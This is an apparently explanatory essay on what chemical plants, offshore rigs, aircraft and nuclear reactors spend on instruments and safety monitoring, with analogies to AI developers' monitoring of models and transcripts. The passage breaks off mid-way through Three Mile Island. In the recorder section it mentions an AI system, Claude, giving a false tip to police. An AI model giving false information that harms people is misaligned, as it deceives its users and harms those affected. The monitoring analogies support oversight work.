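When a company first considers building a plant, its engineers know roughly which large pieces of equipment the process needs, such as reactors, pumps and distillation towers, but they have no detailed drawings from which to count gauges and pipes. They price the large equipment and estimate the other costs from the cost proportions of earlier plants. The total is called the fixed capital investment.

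*Plant economics*, a lecture by Manca at the Politecnico di Milano, gives cost proportions from the 2003 edition of *Plant Design and Economics for Chemical Engineers*, a textbook by Peters, Timmerhaus and West. Installed instruments and controls account for 2 to 12 percent of fixed capital investment, compared with 15 to 40 percent for purchased equipment and 4 to 17 percent for piping. Instruments cost 8 to 50 percent as much as the equipment, including delivery to the site, and Manca suggests 26 percent as a first guess for a chemical plant.

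Manca's worked example starts with €1 million of equipment. The engineer picks a share for each item from its range. The shares add up to 109 percent, so the engineer divides each by 1.09 to bring the total to 100 percent.

| Item | Share picked | Share after scaling | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased equipment | 25% | 22.9% | €1,000,000 |
| Installing the equipment | 9% | 8.3% | €360,000 |
| Instruments and controls | 10% | 9.2% | €400,000 |
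| Piping | 8% | 7.3% | €320,000 |
| Services such as steam and water | 15% | 13.8% | €600,000 |
| Everything else | 42% | 38.5% | €1,680,000 |
| Total | 109% | 100% | €4,360,000 |

The 9.2 percent for instruments follows from the engineer's initial choice of 10 percent. Nobody has yet asked what this plant needs to measure. If the engineer had used the first guess of 26 percent of equipment cost, instruments would have cost €260,000, or 6.2 percent of a slightly smaller total. Manca puts the uncertainty of the whole estimate at 30 percent, or about €1.3 million either way, which is more than three times the instrument budget.

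Engineers use these percentages only early in a project, because more accurate estimates take more work. According to the *Cost Estimation* chapter in an earlier edition of the textbook, which uses 1990 prices, a rough estimate for a project of $10 million to $100 million cost about $13,000 to prepare and could be wrong by more than 30 percent. A detailed one cost about $1 million and should have come within 5 percent. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that universities almost always teach students to estimate a plant's cost by multiplying the cost of its main equipment, but that working engineers use this method far less. The textbook ranges therefore give a rough idea of what plants have cost but are weak evidence of what a company should spend.

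### How the textbook figures have changed

The upper end of the published range has risen with each edition. *Applied Process Control*, which cites the 1980 edition, gives a figure of up to 5 percent of project costs for new plants. *Chemical Process Equipment*, a different textbook, puts process control at "as much as 10%" of total capital for a typical plant on a new site.

| Source of the figure | Share of plant's capital cost | Share of equipment cost |
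|---|---|---|
| 1980 edition, as cited in *Applied Process Control* | up to 5% | 6–30% |
| Edition with 1990 prices | 2–8% | 6–30%, normally 13% |
| 2003 edition | 2–12% | 8–50%, first guess 26% |
| *Chemical Process Equipment* | up to 10% | not given |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The 10 percent in *Chemical Process Equipment* includes design and commissioning, and it is a share of total capital, which normally includes the working cash a plant needs to operate. If working cash is 15 percent of total capital, that figure equals 11.8 percent of fixed capital, close to the top of the 2003 range. The 13 percent in the 1990-price edition is for plants that handle both solids and fluids. For additions to an existing site, that edition gives 9 percent for plants that handle only solids, such as one that makes coal briquettes, and 18 percent for those that handle only fluids, such as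 a distillation unit. These equal 2.3 and 3.7 percent of fixed capital.

Automation probably explains part of the rise. The 1990-price edition notes that computers increase the cost of controls. In its nearly identical example for a highly automated plant, the engineer picks 7 percent for instruments instead of 10, and scaling reduces the 7 percent to 6.4.

### Why the share differs between plants

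Otto, in *Instrumentation in Design* (1962), used Dow Chemical Company records to show how instruments' share of cost varies with the size and type of plant. In continuous plants, where material flows through without stopping, instruments made up 8 to 11 percent of the direct cost of a $1 million project and 6 to 8 percent of an $8 million one. In batch plants, which process one load at a time, the share was about 4 percentage points lower on average. According to Otto, this was because batch plants need simpler instruments and have larger vessels, so equipment makes up more of their cost.

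Large plants probably spend a smaller share on instruments because a big reactor needs about as many thermometers as a small one. By a common rule of thumb, the cost of equipment rises with its capacity to the power 0.6, so doubling the capacity raises the cost by about 52 percent. If the larger plant uses the same instruments at the same price, their share of the equipment cost falls from 26 to 17 percent.

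Two of Otto's statements don't quite fit the rest of the figures. Otto says a $10 million plant would need $400,000 to $600,000 of instruments, or 4 to 6 percent. Since the share is 6 to 8 percent at $8 million, it would have to fall almost as much between $8 million and $10 million as it did between $1 million and $8 million. Continuing the earlier trend gives about 6.8 percent, or $680,000. Otto may have had batch plants in mind as well, but the paper doesn't mention them at that point. Otto also says that adding a $300,000 computer to a $20 million styrene plant would raise its instrument costs from about $800,000 to $1.1 million, and calls this a 31 percent increase, but it is 37.5 percent. The general trend holds despite these discrepancies, though the percentages are clearly approximate.

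Accounting choices also change the share. Dow counted a control valve's wiring, bypass pipe and air supply as instrument costs. Many companies put those under electrical work or piping, so their instrument costs looked lower than Dow's. Dow's instruments cost 160 to 170 percent of their purchase price once installed. At that ratio, instruments bought for $400,000 for a $10 million plant would be 4 percent of the plant's cost by purchase price, but about 6.6 percent with installation included.

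The share can also rise when a company buys no extra instruments. Otto reports that instrument prices had been rising by 7 to 10 percent a year, compared with 4 to 7 percent for equipment. At the midpoint of each range, five years of these increases would raise instruments from 7 to about 8 percent of a plant's cost. Dow had also tended to add analysers, which measure what a liquid or gas contains, only after a plant had been running for a while, so they were not in the original construction budget. By 1962, its engineers were specifying more of them at the design stage.

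Otto thought the industry was approaching "the point of diminishing returns in the sole use of more instrumentation", meaning more controllers that each handled a single reading. Otto expected more benefit from connecting instruments so that a computer could respond to several readings together. This would cost more in total, raising instruments from 4 to 5.4 percent of the plant's cost in the styrene example. The return on further spending therefore depended on what Dow bought next, and a company with enough gauges could still gain from making better use of their readings.

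Better control can also replace spare capacity. If a reaction gives off heat, a company can install an oversized cooler, or it can measure and adjust the reaction more precisely. According to Otto, engineers had often chosen oversized equipment because it was easier and perhaps cheaper, but competition was making that less attractive. A plant with a low instrument share might be poorly monitored, or it might have enough spare capacity that close monitoring matters less.

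### Instruments that run the plant and instruments that protect it

Otto gave mainly commercial reasons for buying instruments: better products, more efficient plants and a stronger position against competitors. Manca's definition of instrumentation and control includes software for optimising production and training operators. If a company puts 9 percent of its capital into this category, only part of that goes to safety.

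Engineers usually separate the system that controls a plant from the one that protects it. The control system continually adjusts valves to keep temperature, pressure and liquid levels where operators want them. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it intervenes only when a reading crosses a danger limit, usually by shutting the process down. The separation matters because a control system failure often causes the emergency. If both systems rely on the same level sensor and it sticks, the tank can overfill without triggering a shutdown.

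Faults are also harder to notice in the safety system than in the control system. Operators soon notice a faulty control system because the product comes out wrong. A safety system may not have to act for years, so nobody notices a fault in it unless someone tests it.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers designing a safety system first decide how often they could tolerate the accident it is meant to prevent, then work out how reliable the system must be, and only then look at the cost. Two international standards, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, define safety integrity levels for specifying that reliability. For a system that rarely has to act, each level is a range of probabilities that the system will fail when it is needed.

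| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The calculation is

highest acceptable chance of failure = tolerable accidents per year / times per year the system is needed

Suppose faults in the control system would overfill a petrol tank once every 10 years, and operators who hear an alarm prevent nine in ten of these overflows. The automatic shutdown is needed for the remaining one, once every 100 years. If the company will tolerate one overflow in 50,000 years, the shutdown may fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed, which requires level 2. If the tank held water, the company might tolerate an overflow every 100 years and need no automatic shutdown.

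Engineers then look for the cheapest way to achieve 1 in 500. If a shutdown system develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per year, and staff test it every *T* years, then roughly

chance of failure when needed = λ × *T* / 2

The formula divides by 2 because a fault begins, on average, halfway between two tests. Suppose a sensor, its logic and its valve together develop a hidden fault once in 50 years, so λ is 0.02 per year. With a test once a year, the chance of failure is 1 in 100, which is five times the allowed level. Testing every two months lowers it to 1 in 600. The company could instead install a second set and keep testing once a year. If a tenth of faults disable both sets, the chance of failure is then about 1 in 900.

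At an assumed $3,000 per test, testing every two months would cost $15,000 a year more than testing annually. A second set of instruments might cost $60,000 to install and $3,000 a year to test, so it would be cheaper than the more frequent testing after five years. This comparison doesn't depend on the plant's total cost.

The method's results are only as reliable as its inputs. If operators respond correctly to half of the alarms instead of nine in ten, the shutdown is needed once every 20 years. The highest acceptable chance of failure then drops to 1 in 2,500, which is level 3, and the equipment and testing become more expensive. The tolerable accident rate is a judgement about how much risk people should bear, and engineers can't derive it from the equipment.

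### What the protective part costs

Manca says there are no guidelines for relating spending on safety, health and the environment to the cost of a plant. But the 1990-price edition lists safety installations at a typical 0.4 percent of fixed capital, with a range of 0.2 to 0.6 percent, and fire protection at a typical 0.5 percent, with a range of 0.3 to 1.0 percent. In a $100 million plant, the two typical figures would total $900,000, compared with $2 million to $8 million for instruments and controls.

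The $900,000 covers only part of the cost of safety, and it may include few instruments. The textbook lists both items under service facilities, alongside steam and waste disposal, and doesn't define "safety installation". An automatic shutdown system could easily be in the instrument budget instead. Stronger vessels and extra space between units also make a plant safer, but their cost appears under equipment and land.

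### Monitoring offshore wells

The US government has published a separate cost for one kind of safety monitoring. In 2010, a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, causing a huge oil spill. In 2016, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore drilling, required some rigs to monitor their wells in real time and store the data onshore. The rule covered rigs with a blowout preventer (the set of valves that can seal a well) on the seabed, floating facilities with the preventer at the surface, and rigs drilling into high-pressure, high-temperature reservoirs.

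In its cost analysis for the rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016), BSEE assumed that monitoring would cost $5,000 per rig per day in equipment and labour. It expected 30 rigs to need new monitoring for 270 days a year, for a total of $40.5 million a year. It assumed that half of the 40 rigs with seabed preventers already had such monitoring and would add no cost.

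A rig with a seabed preventer cost about $1 million a day to run, and one with a surface preventer about $200,000. The same $5,000 of monitoring was therefore 0.5 percent of daily costs on the first rig and 2.5 percent on the second.

BSEE based its $5,000 estimate on its staff's experience, and several companies and industry groups said the estimate was too low. BSEE replied that they were assuming more data exchange than the rule required. It kept the estimate but replaced some detailed instructions with more flexible ones. According to the Congressional Research Service (2016), BSEE put the cost of the whole rule at $890 million over ten years. Monitoring would cost $405 million over that period, nearly half the total if neither figure includes discounting.

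At $40.5 million a year, monitoring would pay for itself if it prevented one accident as costly as BP's every 1,000 years. BSEE noted that BP, which operated the well, had spent more than $14 billion on the response and clean-up, had agreed to pay governments more than $14 billion, and expected to pay businesses and other private claimants at least $12.4 billion. But BSEE estimated benefits only for the rule as a whole, using several assumed reductions in risk, so its analysis doesn't show how much monitoring alone would help.

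Even the favourable result for the whole rule depends largely on a change other than onshore monitoring. Krupnick and Echarte (2018), in *The 2016 Blowout Preventer Systems and Well Control Rule*, calculated that the benefits to industry alone exceeded the costs by more than $500 million over ten years. They attributed this to a part of the rule in which BSEE loosened regulation, letting companies pressure-test blowout preventers every 14 days instead of every 7 during some operations, which saved expensive rig time. The result is therefore little evidence of whether onshore monitoring was worth its cost.

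In 2019, BSEE removed some of the detailed monitoring requirements. Companies had complained that the rules on how onshore staff had to watch and use the data added costs without making drilling much safer. BSEE said in *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) that it had changed 71 of the earlier rule's 342 provisions and that none of the changes contradicted the recommendations made after Deepwater Horizon. In a fact sheet, BSEE (2019) stressed that companies still had to monitor wells in real time.

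*BSEE Proposed Well Control Rule Revisions Cost and Economic Analysis*, a study for the American Petroleum Institute, estimated that the looser wording would save the oil industry $17.6 million on monitoring in the first year and about $20 million two years later. That is roughly half of what BSEE had expected monitoring to cost. The two estimates come from different models, but they suggest that the cost of monitoring depends heavily on what a company must do with the data.

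The US Interior Department, BSEE's parent, later said that the 2019 revision had weakened some safety provisions, and it reversed part of the revision in 2023. In February 2026, BSEE proposed loosening the rule again. According to *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, a timeline from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, the main changes would give companies longer to start investigating equipment failures and reduce the paperwork on outside inspectors.

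### Texas City and Buncefield

Percentages of construction cost leave out the cost of maintaining instruments. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid while restarting part of the plant. The liquid escaped through a stack open to the air, and the explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

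The tower had instruments that should have warned the operators. The liquid normally stood at 6.5 feet but reached 158 feet without their knowing. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reported that the level transmitter was wrongly calibrated, with a setting from data sheets that probably dated from 1975. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) reported that the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was dirty. CSB investigators said in preliminary findings that managers had turned technicians away and signed off on instrument tests "as if they had been done".

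If each of the three instruments had failed independently one time in ten, all three would have failed together once in 1,000 times. But poor maintenance can disable several at once, so adding a fourth might have helped much less than maintaining the first three.

The CSB found that BP had cut budgets despite serious safety deficiencies at the refinery, and that spending decisions had harmed training, control-room staffing and equipment maintenance. EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* (2007) reports that the investigators also criticised OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, for failing to enforce its process safety standard at plants such as this one. The refinery had missed chances to learn from earlier problems, investigating only three of eight known releases from the same disposal system.

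Nine months later, a similar failure destroyed much of the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank and formed a vapour cloud that exploded. The blast injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, largely because it happened early on a Sunday morning. The tank's level gauge had stuck, so operators saw a steady reading as the tank kept filling. British investigators found that the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, when the tank returned to service after maintenance.

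The tank also had an independent switch that should have stopped the flow when the petrol rose too high. It didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The switch's supplier had not made clear to the installers or the depot's operators that the padlock was essential. The depot had paid for both a gauge and a backup, and both would have appeared in a budget.

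Testing too rarely can quickly undo the benefit of good equipment. The shutdown system in the earlier example met its target when staff tested it every two months. If the company spent the same share of construction cost on instruments but staff tested the system only every five years, its chance of failure under the formula for hidden faults would rise from 1 in 600 to 1 in 20, which is 25 times the acceptable level.

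Maintaining instruments can cost as much as buying them. If maintaining the €400,000 of instruments in Manca's example cost 5 percent of their price each year (an assumed rate), the company would spend another €400,000 over 20 years. This spending would be part of the plant's running costs, and a manager looking for savings could cut it without immediately affecting production.

IChemE suggests measuring the percentage of a plant's running time that equipment spends in a failed state, which could have exposed the problem at Texas City. If a plant runs for 300 days a year and an alarm is broken for 30 of them, the figure is 10 percent. On average, that alarm will fail in at least one emergency in ten, so it can't meet even the lowest safety integrity level, however much it cost.

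## What aviation spends on instruments and flight data

Aircraft makers, like refinery builders, buy most of their instruments to run the machine. Avionics, the electronics on board, handle navigation, communication and much of the flying, and make up about 6 to 11 percent of an airliner's price. Airlines spend far less on recorders that preserve evidence for accident investigators and on programmes that analyse data from ordinary flights. Both are closer to what an AI developer means by monitoring.

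### Avionics as a share of an aircraft's price

TTI Europe (2014) published a consultant's estimates for airliners as shares of the price airlines pay. Warwick, writing in Flight International in the 1990s, gave figures for fighters as shares of flyaway cost, the cost of producing an aircraft, excluding development and spare parts. The last two rows of the table are calculated from US Navy budget figures for the F/A-18E/F and US Navy figures for the F-35C.

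| Aircraft | Electronics' share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320, Boeing 737 | 6–7% | price after discounts |
| Boeing 787, Airbus A350 | about 11% | price |
| F-4 fighter | 12% | flyaway cost |
| F-18 fighter | 30% | flyaway cost |
| F/A-18E/F, a later version of the F-18 | 12% | airframe, engines and electronics |
| F-35C fighter | 18% | airframe, engine and electronics |

*Avionic Systems*, a textbook chapter, gives a much higher figure, attributing "as much as 40%" of a new aircraft's cost to avionics. That can't be right for ordinary airliners. TTI Europe's figures put the electronics in an A320 or 737 at about €3 million, which implies that the aircraft cost roughly €50 million. At 40 percent, each would have carried €20 million of electronics, and the 870 single-aisle jets delivered in 2012 would have needed €17 billion. Yet the consultant put the whole world market for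 aircraft electronics at €9.7 billion in 2013.

The figures also depend heavily on accounting, as the two for the F-18 show. The later version probably doesn't contain proportionally less electronics than the original. The Navy's airframe line includes other equipment that the contractor bought, and some of that may be electronics that Warwick's sources counted as avionics.

Spending can also far exceed the estimate while its share of the total stays close to plan. In the 1990s, a team led by Texas Instruments estimated that avionics for the Navy version of the planned Joint Strike Fighter would cost $5.97 million of the aircraft's $32.3 million, or 18.5 percent. That version became the F-35C. In the Navy's figures for 51 early aircraft, electronics cost $28.7 million each, or 18.1 percent of the combined cost of the three items in the table. That amount was nearly five times the estimate,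 and inflation explains only part of the increase.

Warwick describes a better way to decide what to buy. Pilots flew simulated missions while engineers changed one avionics capability at a time and measured the effect on combat performance. The aircraft was just as effective when they coarsened the resolution of the radar's ground images from 0.3 metres to 0.9, so they could specify a cheaper radar. An AI developer could test a monitor the same way, by lowering its sampling rate or using a smaller classifier and counting how many planted attacks it then misses.

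None of these estimates separates monitoring from navigation and control. An airliner's electronics include radios, radar and in-flight entertainment, and about a third are built into other systems, such as the brakes and landing gear. Much of the spending on a fighter's electronics goes to finding and jamming the enemy. A rough comparison suggests that dedicated monitoring equipment is a small part of the total. The electronics on an A320 or 737 cost about $4 million (at 2013 exchange rates). A new cockpit voice recorder costs about $25,000, which is 0.6 percent of that and 0.04 percent of the aircraft's price. Recorders can be cheap partly because they store readings from sensors that the aircraft needs anyway, much as a probe reuses a model's activations.

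Upkeep can take a larger share than purchase. The US Air Force spent about $3 billion on major aircraft repairs in fiscal 1999, a third of it on avionics, according to the National Research Council's *Aging Avionics in Military Aircraft* (2001). The Air Force expected avionics repair costs to rise by about half in five years because suppliers were discontinuing old electronic parts faster and faster. AI developers likewise have to retrain their probes for each new model.

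### Recorders and the value of a life

Cockpit voice recorders store the pilots' conversation and other sounds, and record over the oldest audio when full. Until recently, US rules required them to keep only the last two hours. In July 2017, an Air Canada A320 approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway and descended to 100 feet before climbing away over waiting airliners. Investigators learned of the incident 46 hours later, after the recorder had erased the approach. They listed 14 cases between 2003 and 2018 in which a recorder had overwritten relevant audio, and at least 14 more by January 2024.

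The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now requires new aircraft to keep 25 hours of cockpit audio. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) reports that a 25-hour recorder costs between $0 and $5,209 more than a two-hour one. The agency assumed the full $5,209 for all 30,363 aircraft it expected manufacturers to build over 20 years. After discounting future spending by 7 percent a year, it put the total extra cost at $69.7 million.

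To compare this with safety benefits, the FAA used the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value at $13.7 million for 2024 and $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million in 2012. The value rises with prices and real incomes.

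The FAA then divided the cost by the value of a life and concluded that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented five deaths "at any time in the next 20 years". Five is too low, because the FAA discounted future costs but not future lives. Without discounting, the recorders cost $150.7 million, which equals the value of 11 lives. Discounting both costs and lives also gives 11 if the rule prevents deaths at the same pace as airlines buy the recorders.

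The same calculation helps explain why the FAA didn't require owners to replace the recorders in existing aircraft, where each replacement would cost the full $25,000.

| Which aircraft get 25-hour recorders | Number of aircraft | Cost before discounting | Deaths prevented to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| New aircraft | 30,363 | $151m | 11 |
| Existing aircraft, FAA's count | 23,273 | $582m | 42 |
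| Existing aircraft, accident investigators' count | 13,500 | $338m | 25 |

In 2024, Congress gave airlines six years to fit 25-hour recorders to their existing aircraft. The FAA cited that law as one reason to leave existing aircraft out of its own rule.

The FAA said it had too little data to estimate how many deaths the recorders would prevent, so the break-even number doesn't show that they are worth buying. A recorder helps only if investigators learn something from the audio, someone acts on it, and the change prevents a later accident. But the FAA could still reach a reasonable decision, because the recorders would need to prevent only 11 deaths in 20 years to break even, which is few for a fleet that carries so many people. The real cost is probably lower too, since many new aircraft would have had 25-hour recorders anyway to meet international standards.

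Longer recordings also help only if someone asks for them before they are overwritten. If an aircraft's power is on for 12 hours a day, 25 hours of audio lasts about two days. That would barely have preserved the audio of the San Francisco approach, and it would have lost the audio of a 2013 incident in Austin, Texas, because investigators didn't hear about the incident until four days later. Similarly, an AI developer that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would have lost the evidence of Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, which was discovered after two months.

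### Analysing routine flights

Airlines can also look for safety problems before an accident. In the United States, programmes that do this are called Flight Operational Quality Assurance. *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how they worked at the first four American airlines to adopt them.

A quick access recorder stores readings such as altitude, throttle setting and engine temperature. Modern aircraft of the time provided 200 to 500 kinds of reading, while the law required crash recorders to store only 16 to 29. Every 3 to 20 days, staff removed the disk or memory card and sent it to a central office. A computer there checked the flights for 40 to 80 types of event, such as descending too fast, with different limits for each aircraft type and phase of flight.

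An analyst then checked each event the computer flagged. On one flight, the computer flagged heavy use of the rudder during landing, but the pilot was correcting for a crosswind, so the airline deleted the event from its database. If an event was real, a monitoring team of mostly union pilots looked for the cause. A union representative could contact the crew, and the team could recommend more training, a new procedure or a repair. Staff also counted events over months to see whether a problem was growing.

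One airline found that its pilots descended too fast far more often on the approach to one runway than to others. Air traffic controllers were bringing aircraft in too high, so pilots had to descend steeply. The airline showed its data to the FAA, and the approach was changed. Data from a single flight would not have revealed the pattern, because each crew had made only one steep descent.

GAO also reported a contractor's preliminary estimates of annual costs and savings, which it could not verify. The last row is calculated from them.

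| | 15 aircraft | 50 aircraft | 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment, spread over five years | $98,500 | $259,000 | $492,000 |
| Staff | $385,000 | $500,000 | $775,000 |
| Fuel and engine savings | $445,800 | $1,486,000 | $2,972,000 |
| Savings from fewer accidents | $49,500 | $165,000 | $330,000 |
| Net saving | $11,800 | $892,000 | $2,035,000 |
| Cost per aircraft | $32,200 | $15,200 | $12,700 |

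Staff cost more than equipment at every fleet size, but an airline with 100 aircraft needed only twice the staff budget of one with 15. The cost per aircraft was therefore about 60 percent lower at the larger airline. Similarly, an AI developer's fixed spending on tools becomes a smaller share of its budget as the budget grows.

The estimates also imply that, for a fleet of 50, flight data analysis cost about 0.4 percent of spending on fuel and engine maintenance, or $5 per flight hour. The contractor assumed that the programme would cut fuel use by 0.5 percent and engine maintenance by 1 percent, which implies total spending on fuel and engine maintenance of about $3.9 million per aircraft each year.

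Only a tenth of the expected savings came from reducing accidents. The contractor assumed that airlines lost two aircraft per million departures, at $150 million each, and that the programme would reduce accident costs by 1 percent, a figure GAO calls hypothetical. To cover the programme's costs through safety alone, an airline with 100 aircraft would have needed to reduce accident costs by 3.8 percent, and one with 15 aircraft by nearly 10 percent. Airliner crashes have become much rarer since 1997, which further weakens the financial case based on safety alone.

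A regulator using the FAA's current value of a life would count 100 deaths in one crash as $1.37 billion, about nine times the contractor's figure for a lost aircraft. An airline that considers only its own costs may therefore spend too little on this kind of monitoring, and so may an AI developer if most of the harm from its models falls on other people.

Concern about how flight data would be used was a bigger obstacle than money. Airlines and pilots worried that the FAA would use the data to punish them, that journalists would obtain it, or that lawyers would demand it after a crash. To win the unions' agreement, airlines promised not to discipline pilots over the data and usually removed identifying details within a week. Three of the four airlines destroyed detailed records within 30 days. These promises cost little, but without them the airlines might have had no data to analyse. AI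 developers face similar objections from customers and from employees whose work with agents they monitor, though they don't need a model's consent to read its transcripts.

Airlines could also start by equipping only a few aircraft, which is enough to find broad trends, but they have to equip every aircraft to catch faults in individual ones. Similarly, an AI developer can find broad trends in a sample of agents' transcripts but has to check all of them to catch faults in individual transcripts.

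### What software certification adds

Aircraft makers also spend heavily on checking software before it flies, which is a safety cost but not a monitoring cost. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sorts programs into five levels by what could happen if they failed. At the highest level, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, engineers must trace every requirement to code and tests, have others check their work, and show that the tests exercise each condition in every decision in the program. At the lowest level, where a failure would not affect safety, the standard requires almost nothing.

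Good figures for the cost are scarce. According to flightchandra (2026), a personal blog on aircraft costs, certification can add 40 to 60 percent to the cost of developing software, and the equivalent standard for electronic hardware typically adds 30 to 50 percent. The blog gives no evidence for either range, so they are only a rough guide. If the software range is right, certification makes up 29 to 38 percent of the final development cost (40/140 to 60/160).

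That bill has grown along with the software. Virginia Tech's *Cost Considerations* (2024), a set of lecture slides, says that the amount of code on aircraft has doubled every four years, and that the Boeing 787 has 42 times as much as the 757 of 1983. Sorting software by how dangerous a failure would be keeps the cost down. If an aircraft has $3 million of flight-control software and $7 million of entertainment software, spending 60 percent more on all of it would add $6 million, but spending 60 percent more on only the flight controls would add $1.8 million.

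### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show that spending on instruments can be a poor measure of safety. Boeing had added software, called MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when it seemed to be pointing too high. Each aircraft had two vanes on the sides of the fuselage that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

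On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Indonesia fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots switched off the motor that moves the tail. The pilots reported some of the symptoms, and mechanics cleared the aircraft to fly again. It crashed the following morning, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another vane gave false readings on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and 157 people died. Regulators around the world then grounded the fleet.

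Pilots should have had a warning that the two vanes disagreed. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display. Boeing found the error in 2017 and planned to fix it in a 2020 software update. The alert did not work on either aircraft that crashed.

A working alert would not have stopped MCAS, and the pilots might still have struggled to work out what was happening, but it might have been more useful to mechanics. Indonesian investigators concluded that without it, the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight could not report that the vanes disagreed, so mechanics had no such report to help them find the faulty one. The aircraft had recorded both vanes' readings, but nobody compared them before the next flight.

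In January 2020, Boeing put its costs from the grounding at $18.6 billion, mostly for compensating airlines and for disrupted production. That was about $48 million for each of the 387 aircraft in service when the grounding began, or 12 times the value of all the electronics on an ordinary 737 by TTI Europe's estimate. Using the US Department of Transportation values for 2018 and 2019, the 346 deaths count as another $3.7 billion. (This is a measure for weighing risks in advance, and has nothing to do with what the families were owed.)

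Boeing could have prevented the crashes without buying another vane. It later changed MCAS to compare the two vanes already on the aircraft and to stay off if they disagreed. The alert's software was also already on board. Instruments would have made up almost the same share of the price of the faulty aircraft and the corrected one. Extra certification testing under DO-178C might not have helped either, because MCAS met its specification, which mistakenly let one bad reading move the tail repeatedly.

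Boeing was mainly trying to save on training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, so it had a strong reason to keep MCAS from looking like a major change. A larger instrument budget would not have removed that incentive.

More equipment can still be worth buying. With two vanes, software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it can only switch itself off. European regulators pressed Boeing to add a third source, calculated from other sensors, so that the aircraft could identify the bad reading.

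The loss doesn't justify a much larger instrument budget for every aircraft, though. Doubling the electronics on all of the roughly 5,000 aircraft that airlines had ordered would have cost around $20 billion. With a combined loss of $22.3 billion, that would have been worthwhile only if the crashes had about a 90 percent chance of happening without the extra equipment and no chance with it. If the chance had been 1 in 100, Boeing could have justified spending up to $223 million on prevention, which would have paid for a lot of engineering time to find out what happened when a single vane failed.

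## What nuclear power spends on instruments and safety

Instruments and controls account for about 3 percent of the direct cost of building a large American reactor, near the bottom of the textbook range for chemical plants. Safety as a whole takes a much larger share, but most of that money goes into concrete, backup pumps, paperwork and quality checks. The control room at Three Mile Island had many gauges and alarms when nuclear power's best-known instrument failure happened there in 1979.

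### Instruments in the construction accounts

The US Department of Energy's Energy Economic Data Base divided the cost of a power station into numbered accounts so that engineers could compare designs. *PWR12-BE Tables*, from the documentation for Argonne National Laboratory's cost-estimating program ACCERT, gives the accounts for a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, in 2017 dollars. The direct cost, which covers equipment, materials and installation labour, is $2.58 billion. The table shows the items most closely related to monitoring the plant.

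| Item | Cost | Share of direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor instruments and controls | $61.4m | 2.4% |
| Turbine instruments and controls | $19.5m | 0.8% |
| Power and control wiring | $58.7m | 2.3% |
| Sampling and leak detection | $2.3m | 0.1% |
| Technical support centre | $2.2m | 0.1% |
| Total | $144.2m | 5.6% |

The first two rows give the usual figure of $81 million, or 3.1 percent. Accounts of this kind cover control panels, plant computers, radiation monitors and the tubing that connects gauges to pipes. The total of 5.6 percent is too high for instruments alone, because the wiring row includes cables that carry power to pumps and motors.

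The 3.1 percent could also be too low. ACCERT has a separate line for instruments that the reactor's supplier provides, and sets it at zero. If those instruments cost another $61 million, the share would rise to 5.4 percent.

Direct cost excludes engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, but a chemical plant's fixed capital investment includes them. If these indirect costs were half as large as the direct ones, instruments would make up 2.1 percent of the total. That would put a reactor barely inside the textbook range for chemical plants, 2 to 12 percent, even though operators watch reactors more closely than almost any other machine.

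The share is low because everything around the instruments is expensive. The containment building, the thick shell meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, costs $183 million, more than twice as much as all the instruments. Poor management lowers the share further. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) reports that rework, indirect costs and low productivity have made labour a growing part of the cost of Western reactors. ACCERT's model assumes a project that went well (the "BE" in its name stands for "better experience"). If a badly run project paid the same for instruments but 50 percent more for everything else, the instruments' share of direct cost would fall from 3.1 to 2.1 percent.

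### The light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have. Pressure in the cooling system had risen, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

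A light on the control panel went out when the control system signaled the valve to close, whether or not the valve closed. The operators saw that the light was out and concluded that the valve had shut.

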